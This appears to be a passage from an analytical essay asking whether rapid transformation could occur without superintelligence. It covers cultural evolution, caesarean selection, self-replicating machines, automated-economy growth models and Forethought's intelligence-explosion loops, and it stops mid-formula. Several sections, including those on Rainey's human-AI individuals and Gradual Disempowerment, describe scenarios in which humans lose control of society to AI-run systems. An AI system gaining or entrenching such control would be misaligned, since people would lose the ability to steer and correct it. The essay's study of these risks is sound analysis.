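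Waring and Wood's model has three stages. Genes that help people learn from one another spread first. Genes and culture then evolve together, as dairy farming and the ability to digest milk in adulthood did. Finally, people solve most problems culturally before genes can respond. Waring and Wood think humans entered this last stage recently and are still far from its end. By then, groups would control reproduction through laws, customs and medical facilities, and group membership would determine nearly all the differences in people's survival and number of children. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes the result as a society of "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through cultural change.

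### Could anyone measure the change?

Waring and Wood propose two indices, each of which would rise from about 0 at the start of the transition to about 1 at the end. One measures how far culture, instead of genes, accounts for the differences between people:

T_P = η_C²/(η_C² + η_G²)

Here η_C² is the share of the variation in a trait that culture explains, and η_G² is the share that genes explain. If culture explained 30 per cent of the variation and genes 20 per cent, the index would be 0.6. The other index is the share of the variation in fitness, roughly the number of surviving children, that comes from differences between groups:

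T_ω = σ²_group/σ²_total

These indices make the theory more testable, but they measure differences between people, not how much people depend on culture. If every country had equally good hospitals, everyone might depend on them to survive, but hospitals would no longer explain why people live longer in some countries than in others, and T_ω could fall. Similarly, if every child received the same excellent schooling, genes would explain more of the remaining differences in what children learned, and T_P would fall. The indices could therefore fall even as people became completely dependent on culture.

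To make the point more simply, Waring asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more to how your life turns out. For income or access to medicine, the country may well matter more. But the preprint acknowledges that genes still play "an overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits, so the trend the theory describes is far from complete.

Waring and Wood also suggest that falling birth rates are perhaps the strongest evidence for pre-emption, because people now put their effort into passing on skills and wealth instead of genes. The decline fits their theory, but cheap contraception, expensive housing or a wish for more free time could each reduce births without any shift in the human system of inheritance.

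### Caesarean section as a test case

Caesarean section shows how a technology can change the gene pool of a population that uses it. When a baby can't fit through the mother's pelvis, both now often survive, whereas in the past one or both often died. Genes that contribute to a poor fit can therefore pass to the next generation.

Philipp Mitteroecker, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues built a model of difficult births in 2016. Larger newborns are healthier on average, and a narrow pelvis may support a woman's internal organs better. Natural selection therefore favours a tight fit, but a fit that is even slightly too tight is disastrous because the baby gets stuck. *Humans are not unique*, a 2026 review of difficult births in mammals, explains why some births always go wrong in such a model. People vary in size, so if the average fit is close to the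 best possible one, a few births will be past the "cliff edge" where the baby gets stuck.

The model predicted that regular use of caesareans had already increased the rate of births with too tight a fit by 10 to 20 per cent, according to University of Vienna's *Risk of Caesarean section is heritable*. A rough calculation with the breeder's equation gives a similar figure:

1. Suppose that 30 births in every 1,000 once had too tight a fit, and that these mothers and babies left no further descendants. If tightness of fit follows a bell curve, losing the tightest 3 per cent makes the average fit of the rest looser by 0.07 standard deviations.
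2. If half of that difference is heritable, the next generation's fit is looser by 0.035 standard deviations. Before caesareans, the advantages of large babies and narrow pelvises tightened it again by the same amount, so the average stayed where it was.
3. Caesareans prevent the losses, but the advantages remain. After two generations, the average fit is tighter by 0.07 standard deviations, and about 35 births in every 1,000 are too tight, an increase of 17 per cent.

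The result depends on the assumption that large babies still have an advantage over small ones. If hospitals now care for small babies so well that this advantage is gone, selection no longer favors a tighter fit between the baby and the birth canal, and the increase disappears.

Gizmodo also objected that the researchers had no evidence from real births and that the selection in their model was very weak. *Are C-sections changing the maternal pelvis?* (2016), a post on the obstetrician's blog The Skeptical OB, disputed the idea of a fixed cliff edge. The bones of a baby's skull can slide over one another during birth, so whether the head fits depends on more than its size.

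Researchers also dispute why human birth is difficult. The traditional explanation, known as the obstetrical dilemma, is that babies have large brains while walking upright keeps the mother's pelvis narrow. Dunsworth, in *There is no ‘obstetrical dilemma’*, rejects this explanation and calls for fewer medical interventions in childbirth. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, a 2023 reply to such critics, defends it but acknowledges that modern medical records may not reliably show how natural selection worked in the past. For example, very large babies may have been rare before farming because people ate less.

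Newer evidence favours the prediction. Watson and colleagues (2026) combined measurements of mothers and babies into a single score for how well they fit, and KLI, an Austrian institute for research on evolution, reports that the results support the model. Mitteroecker co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check. Better nutrition can also make babies larger within a generation or two, which makes any genetic change hard to isolate.

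Even if the prediction is right, genes have had a small effect compared with medicine. The Skeptical OB quotes the predicted increase as a rise from 30 to 36 births per 1,000. *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’*, a 2025 study of American families, reports that more than one in five births worldwide, and nearly one in three in the United States, are by caesarean. That is at least 200 births in every 1,000, and evolution accounts for perhaps six of them. Doctors and patients changed how children are born within two or three generations, with little change in the human body.

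### Does faster adaptation lead to a singularity?

Culture outpaced genes long ago, but it can be much faster than genes without accelerating. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) describes a human dependence on accumulated knowledge that goes back deep into the Stone Age. People spread into deserts and the Arctic by inventing clothes, shelters and hunting methods, but for most of that time the world changed very little within a lifetime.

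A singularity would require cultural change itself to speed up. Waring and Wood propose a feedback loop in which larger groups adapt faster and better-adapted groups grow larger. They cite a study of Pacific islands, where larger populations had more complex technology. Their loop resembles Kremer's loop between people and ideas, so it has the same weakness now that birth rates are falling. Groups could keep growing for a while by joining together, but once everyone belongs to one network, it can gain members only if the population grows.

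Some inventions might speed up later inventing without a larger population. Writing, for example, lets people learn from strangers and from the dead. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a 2016 paper on abrupt changes in culture, proposes that an innovation can change how culture evolves and so cause a sudden burst of new tools. It notes that researchers have usually attributed such bursts to outside events or new mental abilities. If the proposal is right, a burst of invention does not prove that people had become cleverer.

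In his analogy with natural selection, however, Vinge attributes humans' leap beyond other animals to a better kind of mind. If he was right, another change on that scale would also require better minds.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes human success to knowledge built up over many generations. He argues that people are not especially good at solving survival problems alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people, who had lived in the area for thousands of years, gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers gathered nardoo themselves but did not follow the full method, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it.

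Burke and Wills had human brains and a strong reason to solve the problem, but they lacked the local tradition. Henrich also describes tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration.

The early archaeological record partly supports Vinge. According to Waring and Wood, stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because the brains of early humans limited what they could learn and pass on. Brain size tripled during human evolution, and toolmaking eventually became much more complex. Bigger brains may have evolved because learning from others was so useful, but even then culture would have contributed by helping to create better minds.

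Later history fits Henrich's account better. Carter (2011), in *Hominid evolution*, divides the human past into a phase in which brains grew and a faster phase in which technology and population grew instead. The faster phase began when our species appeared a few hundred thousand years ago. Farming, writing and industry all developed during that phase, and none of them required a new kind of brain.

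Henrich's argument also weakens Vinge's expectation that technology would become too complicated for human designers. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, even hunter-gatherers know more as a group than any one of them can master. People have dealt with this since the Stone Age by specialising and sharing what they know. Specialists might still fail to coordinate well enough to build some future technology, but no single person would need to understand all of it.

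Cultural change can therefore accelerate without better minds. A leap as large as the one from ape to human may still require them, since nobody knows of a comparable leap that happened without them.

### When separate creatures become one

Besides speeding up adaptation, tools could transform human life by changing what counts as an individual. Biologists call it an "evolutionary transition in individuality" when units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole.

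Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, are the best-known example. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began to live inside another microbe, and the two came to depend on each other. The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes, and others moved to the host's nucleus. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes of its own and can't survive outside a cell. It still divides, but the cell controls when, and it reaches the next generation only inside an egg.

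In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI could combine in a similar way. According to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that people shape AI, and AI increasingly shapes how people think and act. If this continues, AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", with humans as some of its parts. Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict whether this would benefit people, and they want to steer it so that humans keep control of their own lives.

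Heavy dependence on AI would not by itself turn people and AI into a new kind of individual. People have long depended on fire, but people and fire do not reproduce as a unit. Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that combinations of people and AI would also have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass their differences on. Natural selection could then act on each combination as a whole.

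| Role of AI | How it continues | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Engineers keep updating the same system | No |
| Independent partner | AI systems copy themselves and evolve | Yes, if the two lineages become tied together |
| Inherited part | Each child receives a system derived from its parents' systems | Yes |

Shared infrastructure could change human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. Suppose one central AI ran the world's schools, hospitals and dating services. It would strongly affect who had children, but the children would inherit only human genes and ordinary culture. The AI would persist as part of the environment, and no combination of human and AI would have descendants of its own. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description.

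If the AI systems were independent partners, they would have descendants too. Human and AI lineages could become as dependent on each other as the two microbes that formed the first complex cells. Their interests might also conflict, and something would have to stop one side from exploiting the other.

AI could be inherited without copying itself or being put into human cells, if a rule linked each child's system to its parents' systems. Rainey imagines a society in which every child receives an AI system based on those of its parents, including what those systems have learned from the parents. Families with more useful systems might have more surviving children, who would inherit both the systems and their parents' genes.

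Today's technology is a long way from this. Natural selection can only act on differences that last. Parents pass on devices and accounts, but if a company regularly replaces the model behind everyone's assistant, the replacement erases most of the differences between families.

Businesses might begin to evolve by natural selection sooner than families. They already vary and compete, but a successful firm doesn't normally produce offspring that closely resemble it. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm stored its routines and its methods for training and making decisions in a portable AI system. Its owners could copy the system to another location and hire people there to work with it. Firms that produced the most faithful and successful copies would spread, and they would probably keep the workers who followed the system best.

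Rainey warns that humans would not necessarily control a combination of humans and AI just because they created AI. In the origin of complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion. People could likewise become essential but subordinate parts. The paper sets out how researchers could recognise such a change but does not predict that it will happen, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

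### Control without reproduction

The metasystem transitions in Sandberg's overview resemble transitions in individuality, but they require a new level of control, not reproduction. The physicist and cyberneticist Valentin Turchin introduced the idea in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), which describes the evolution of mind as a series of such steps. In his account, animals gained control of their movements, then of their reflexes, and later the ability to learn new associations. Human thought added control of associations, and culture then added control of thought.

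The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applied the idea to the whole world. He thinks people, computers and the links between them are forming a "global brain", which will coordinate a planetary superorganism much as a nervous system coordinates an animal.

The first complex cells count as a transition under both theories, because they gained a new level of control and also reproduced. A global brain would count only under Turchin's. There would be only one, with no offspring or rivals, so natural selection couldn't improve it. Its organisation would have to come from design or from competition among its parts. Rainey's shared infrastructure is similar, since a central AI could control a great deal without becoming part of an individual that reproduces.

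If a worldwide system made most important decisions, its control over human affairs might matter more to people than whether it could reproduce. But a system that coordinated everyone well enough to be worth calling a brain might meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, and Heylighen expects it to be far more intelligent than any person. His version is therefore a poor example of a singularity without superintelligence.

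### How deep, and how fast?

A transition in individuality would meet the test of a lasting break better than it would meet the other three tests. If people could have children only as part of a larger unit, and that unit decided when, human life would lose one of its most basic features. A state that controlled artificial wombs would be an extreme case. The change could also be impossible to reverse. For example, no mitochondrion is known to have gone back to living as a free bacterium, and it would need hundreds of genes that it no longer has.

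The transition would probably be much too slow for Vinge's kind of singularity. Waring and Wood think predicting when it would be complete is far beyond present science, and the University of Maine suggests that the change could define our species for millennia. Natural selection among families with inherited AI would also be slow, because each generation would still need time to grow up. Biologists usually measure past major transitions in millions of years, so even ten thousand years would be very fast by comparison, but nobody alive at the time would experience it as a turning point. Copied businesses are the most likely exception to this slow pace, because a company can open a new branch in months.

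If the change is slow, demographers and economists could still predict the next few decades from the last few, even if nobody could describe the final result. Waring and Wood's predictions include greater dependence on medicine and more group control over reproduction and child-rearing. They think popular ideas of a technological singularity are incomplete without this long shift in inheritance.

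A transition in individuality does not require superintelligence, because it changes which units reproduce rather than how well they think. The nucleus controls a cell without any intelligence. An AI system that ran a chain of copied businesses might be no smarter than an ordinary manager, and would only have to be easier to copy.

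## Could machines replace people without being smarter than people?

*Can machines take over without intelligence?*, a question from a forum about building fictional worlds, describes a world where specialised, "relatively dumb" machines do all the mining, farming, building and transport that people need. Machines also build, maintain and repair all the machines. People become idle consumers, and a policy or a disaster then causes the population to start shrinking. The writer asks whether machines have then taken over without superintelligence.

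The story is consistent, but it combines a fall in the need for human workers with a fall in population, and either could happen without the other. It also leaves open what the machines would do after the last customer died. An automated bakery that only fills orders, for example, would stop baking. Machines would take people's place, rather than just outlast them, only if something kept the system running. A standing instruction to build more machines might be enough.

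### Machines that need people

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were building the machines that would succeed them as rulers of the Earth. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than plants or animals, and that engineers were giving them a power of self-regulation that would do for them what intellect had done for people. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

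Butler expected the machines to treat people well, because they would need people to feed and repair them and help produce their young. Each side would depend on the other, at least until machines developed their own reproductive organs. But he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

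In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, a scholar makes a fuller version of the argument. The scholar fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. The scholar answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it depends on bumblebees to reproduce. People could be part of the machines' reproductive system, as bees are part of the clover's. Butler adds that a machine doesn't have to make copies of itself to reproduce, since butterflies lay eggs that can only later become butterflies.

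Clover has spread over a great deal of land without any intelligence, so machines might spread without it too. But clover would die out if bees stopped pollinating it. As long as machines need people to build and repair them, people can stop them from spreading, and Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly also holds. Both safeguards would disappear if machines could do this work without people.

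### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam gave the singularity its name, also showed how a machine could reproduce. In a 1949 lecture, he began with the puzzle that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated, yet machines seem unable to do the same. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for assembling it. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

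In that lecture, von Neumann, in *Re-evaluation of the Problems of Complicated Automata*, imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. The machine has a builder, a copier and a controller, and it carries a tape that describes all three. It reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes extra copies of the tape.
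2. The builder follows the instructions on one copy and assembles a new builder, copier and controller from the loose parts.
3. The controller attaches another copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it.

The design avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions by using the tape in two ways. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

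None of the three components can reproduce alone, and none is intelligent. The controller only switches the others on and off, connects parts and separates them. The tape can also describe an extra device, so that the machine makes something useful each time it reproduces. If a random change alters the description of that device, later generations inherit the change. Most random changes elsewhere leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

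Von Neumann concluded that machines can build only machines simpler than themselves until they reach a critical level of complexity, after which construction can become "explosive", with each machine building others more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts. Good's intelligence explosion has the same form, but von Neumann's does not require the machines to understand what they are doing.

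The design has large gaps. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, notes that it doesn't cover fuel or energy and has no maintenance system, so outside damage could easily stop it. The machine also finds its parts ready-made, whereas making the parts is most of the work in a real factory. Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for an imaginary grid of squares, where a single machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. No one ran even a simplified version of it on a computer until 1995.

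### Molecular assemblers

A machine that built things from atoms would not need manufactured parts. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build products by putting molecules in place one at a time. Some could build more assemblers. Molecular assemblers are the usual example of a technology that might cause a singularity without AI.

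*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's calculation of how fast self-replicating machines might multiply. He assumed a replicator would contain a billion atoms, including its arms and a simple computer. If it assembled a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into 69 billion. If they were made of carbon, together they would weigh only about a milligram, but eight hours later they would weigh a tonne.

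This arithmetic led to the fear of "grey goo", a mass of runaway replicators that consumes everything around it. Drexler had warned of runaway replicators himself, but he later argued that manufacturers would not need to build them. He and Chris Phoenix described the alternative in their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports their conclusion that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe, although the laws of physics allow runaway replicators.

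Vinge thought nanotechnology would stall without superintelligence because its tools and designs would become too complex. That is a serious objection to the idea that people could invent an assembler, and forty years after Drexler's book nobody has built a general-purpose one. The objection is much weaker once a working replicator exists, because it could multiply without any new ideas, as bacteria do. If ordinary engineers managed to design the first one, the rest of the change could be extremely fast.

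### How fast could an automated economy grow?

An industrial economy already makes all its own parts, because its mines, mills and factories supply one another. But it can't manufacture workers, which limits how fast it grows. If a country doubled its machines but not its workforce, many of the new machines would stand idle, so output would fall well short of doubling.

If machines did all the work, doubling the machines would double the output. Economists write this as

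Y = AK

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year. Capital and output then both grow at the rate

g = sA − δ

If half of output goes into new capital (s = 0.5), each unit of capital produces its own value in a year (A = 1), and a tenth of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.1), then the growth rate is 0.4 and output doubles in about 1.7 years. At 3 per cent growth, a good rate for today's world economy, doubling takes about 23 years.

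The doubling time depends heavily on how much people consume. It would be about seven years if they consumed four-fifths of output, roughly the share consumed in the United States today, and nine months if they consumed nothing.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, made a similar calculation with real data. US government tables for 2017 list what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment industries own. Binder replaced the human workers with robots and computers, then used von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which such a network of industries can expand. By this calculation, output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested half of it.

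Binder assumes machines that can do people's work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence and no other new technology. When the number of workers is fixed, growth usually depends on new ideas, but an economy whose workers are machines can grow by building more of them.

The robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out Binder's calculation in detail, also tests a case where robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computing power. In that case, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

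Growth could be faster than this, because the 2017 factories were designed for human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* accounts for production methods better suited to robots and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

An actual economy would take several years to approach such rates, because it would start with few robots and too few tools to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, although production was doubling every six months. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement, would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

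Once the expansion was under way, machines could outnumber people long before the human population had shrunk much. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years. If there were 30 million robots and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber today's 8.2 billion people in a little over eight years. Spears and colleagues project that even if fertility everywhere moved gradually towards 1.2 children per woman after 2100, the human population would not fall to one billion until about 2340.

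### What would make the growth hyperbolic?

With A constant, growth is fast but exponential. It becomes hyperbolic if A keeps rising as the economy grows. Sandberg reviews the general rule:

dX/dt = gX^φ

When φ is 1, growth is exponential. When φ is greater than 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Machines could raise φ above 1 by doing research as well as production. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that this could make growth explode even if ideas get harder to find. If the economy needs sixteen times as many machines to double A, each doubling of the machines raises A by 19 per cent, so the next one takes 16 per cent less time, ignoring wear. If the first doubling takes 1.7 years, the formula reaches infinity after about 11 years.

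Bloom's estimates made runaway growth look very unlikely with a fixed number of researchers, but here the number of researchers grows with the economy. The process resembles Kremer's loop between people and ideas, but without the fall in birth rates that occurs as people get richer.

Sandberg also describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which machines join the computer scientists who improve computers. The machines only have to become cheaper, not better than human researchers, and one trained machine can be copied many times. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, then faster as more researchers work on it. If yearly spending initially buys machines equal to 1 per cent of the human researchers, the formula reaches infinity after 21.5 years. With a hundred times as much spending, it takes 4.6 years.

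These dates are no more believable than von Foerster's. Solomonoff's assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast is optimistic, and any real process would reach some limit before the date arrived. The models do show that growth can accelerate because there are more minds, even if the minds themselves don't improve.

### Copies of human minds

Whole brain emulation would produce human-level minds without anyone having to understand how to design intelligence. An emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person does. A company could scan one excellent engineer and run a thousand copies, all of whom would already know the job, whereas raising and training a thousand human engineers takes more than twenty years.

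Hanson has studied the economics of emulations since the 1990s. As Sandberg summarises it, the number of emulations would grow explosively, limited mainly by the cost of the computers that run them. Competition between so many workers would push down wages. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggested that the economy might double every month or so.

In Hanson's earlier model of machine intelligence, the economy's doubling time falls to months. At first, computers do different work from people, so cheaper computers make human workers more valuable. Once machines can do the same work for less, wages begin to fall along with the price of computers. Machines might replace people as the dominant part of the economy in only a few years. People who owned enough of the machines could still become richer, but those with only their labour to sell would become much poorer.

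Brain emulations are the clearest example of minds that could transform the economy without being smarter than ours, since each would have the abilities of a person who once lived. The example is less clear if they run much faster than a brain, because they might then count as speed superintelligences. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the doubling times for an emulation economy are estimates about a technology that may never exist.

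### Would industry or intelligence grow first?

Automated factories could also make the computers that run AI, so industrial growth and AI progress would affect each other. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in which AI takes over work that leads to more or better AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
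|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on AI programs and training | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and the equipment that makes them | Many months to adapt factories and produce chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining their materials | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements about each loop alone, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Chip production has the highest figure because twice as many robots can build about twice as much, if raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve robot design even slightly, output more than doubles.

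Any of the loops could begin with AI that only matches the people now doing the work. But the software and chip-technology loops work largely by making AI more capable, so if they succeed, superintelligence is likely to appear early. The chip-production loop, however, could run for some time by making more of the same machines.

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because AI companies can automate software work without waiting for factories. If that loop accelerates strongly, superintelligence could arrive within months, before the industrial explosion. Forethought also considers a gradual scenario, in which better software and chip designs do not make progress accelerate on their own. Growth then depends on building factories, and significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and industrial expansion. In that scenario, machines could transform the economy before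 any of them greatly exceeded the best human minds.

### What could hold the machines back?

Automation may leave out a few tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues showed that such tasks can limit the growth of the whole economy, however productive everything else becomes. If every car needs a part that only people can make, car production can't grow faster than people can make that part, even if robots produce a million car bodies a day.

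Binder replies that automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. If people must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short, provided all workers move to that task. That growth would take a century at 3 per cent a year but only four to seven years at Binder's rates, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last tasks too.

This reply works best when most people can learn the remaining task. Millions of former drivers and cashiers could care for children, but few could quickly learn to adjust the machines that make advanced chips. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised chip production as a possible bottleneck because it is complex and takes years to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but acknowledged not having studied the problem in detail. A part can account for a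 small share of spending and still be hard to make, and a shortage of one machine may not show up in figures for a whole industry.

Natural resources are a weaker objection than they seem. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing the economy. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from 2 per cent in 1900. If the economy grew tenfold, that figure would fall to nearly 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and it is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust.

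Energy is a tighter limit. Building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains how energy limits economic growth. Each industry has a payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. The economy cannot grow faster than the essential industry with the longest payback time allows, and with current technology that industry is energy.

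Exponential growth must end eventually, even in space. Sandberg notes that the volume an expanding civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. But growth could be enormous before it ends. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, using energy captured on Earth.

People might also decide they have enough. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers answered that growth doesn't need consumers if the machines' owners want unlimited amounts of something, such as military power, or want to remake the world to fit their religion. Binder expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. Competition could therefore keep the machines multiplying after human needs were met,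 supplying the motive missing from the forum story.

### Can the machines really be unintelligent?

The history of robots casts doubt on the forum story's assumption that specialised machines could maintain the whole system. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or think. Engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense, so the arms were useful mainly where nothing unexpected happened. Meanwhile, people used remote controls to handle radioactive material and perform surgery with simple mechanical arms, because the operators supplied the intelligent control that industrial robots lacked.

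Repairs are especially hard to plan in advance. Von Neumann explained that the computers of his time stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it. The engineer could divide the machine in two, see which half was faulty, and repeat until only the broken part remained. This method works for one fault but not for several. A world of machines would always contain many faults, including kinds nobody had seen.

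Living things show that self-reproduction and self-repair do not require general intelligence. A forest grows, spreads and recovers from fires without any intelligence directing it, and Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies can double in days. But evolution took billions of years to produce such organisms, and they did not also have to produce hospitals or telephones. To build a self-maintaining economy within a century, engineers would probably have to give its machines something like human flexibility.

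This makes the forum story unlikely in its original form, but it could work without superintelligence. Ordinary people already maintain the world's machines by specialising and sharing what they know. Machines with similar abilities could do the same. They would have to be much smarter than today's factory robots, but they would not need to surpass the people they replaced.

### What happens when nobody needs people?

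*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a machine seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, voters, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Each replacement may be reasonable, since a firm that keeps its human managers may lose to a competitor that replaces them with AI. But together the replacements could leave people unable to change society's direction.

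The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could make it easier to replace people elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. Their argument requires AI that is good enough and cheap enough to replace people, but it doesn't require any single system that can outwit everyone.

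Binder describes how this process could also weaken citizens' political power. Governments have long needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave citizens some power over their rulers. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Engines replaced horses in farming and war in a similar way.

The comparison with oil states has limits, because rights can survive after the economic reason for them weakens. Norway has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes although they no longer work. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows how well rights would last if almost no one's work mattered.

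Unlike horses, people can also vote, own property and see what is coming. They could use the power they still have to secure a share of the machines before their labour loses its value. Binder estimates that within about a decade of full automation, everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now. The obstacles would be political, since the same factories could make houses or weapons.

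Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need human help to reproduce. Full automation would remove that need, so his argument would fail. His warning about dependence on machines would still apply, because people who relied on automatic farms and power stations could not destroy them without starving.

### Would it be a singularity?

The fastest doubling of world output so far took 15 years, so doubling every one or two years would be roughly ten times as fast, even if growth stayed exponential rather than becoming hyperbolic.

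For most of history, nearly everyone has had to work or depend on someone who did. Ending that would be at least as big a change as the move from hunting to farming. Whether it ended human affairs as we know them would depend more on who held power than on whether people worked. People who owned the machines and still governed themselves might live much as they would in a very comfortable retirement. But if people had lost their influence, they would no longer make the main decisions about their future, and they might be unable to reverse the change.

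Some forecasts would still work. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the industry tables that Binder uses, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right within a couple of percentage points. Similar methods might predict how much steel or electricity an automated economy would produce, but they could not predict who would control it, what it would build or how people would live. Past politics would be a poor guide because every government so far has needed the people it ruled.

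Machines with human-level ability could therefore automate work quickly, extensively and in ways that are hard to foresee, but it is difficult to exclude superintelligence from this process. Binder holds technology fixed to make the calculation possible, but expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and invent technology of their own. A singularity without superintelligence would have to be complete before that happened.

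## Would rapid change bring superintelligence with it anyway?

Binder's automated economy, like other kinds of rapid change, might not stay free of superintelligence for long. Ordinary people might be unable to keep up, which would stall the change. Or they might keep up only by becoming a collective superintelligence or by running human minds at enormous speed. In any case, a society powerful enough to transform the world might soon build a superintelligence.

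### Could ordinary people absorb the change?

Vinge worried that people would never properly absorb their new technology, and the difficulty is real. An invention changes little until people choose it, check that it works, fit it into what they already do and learn to use it. If invention became ten times faster but these steps did not, most inventions would go to waste.

Software development offers a partial test, because AI has sped up writing code far more than the work that follows. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer,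 and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Programmers talk of finishing in minutes what used to take a whole day, according to MIT Sloan, yet they release only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If the two inputs start out equally important, the output of a stage is

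Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

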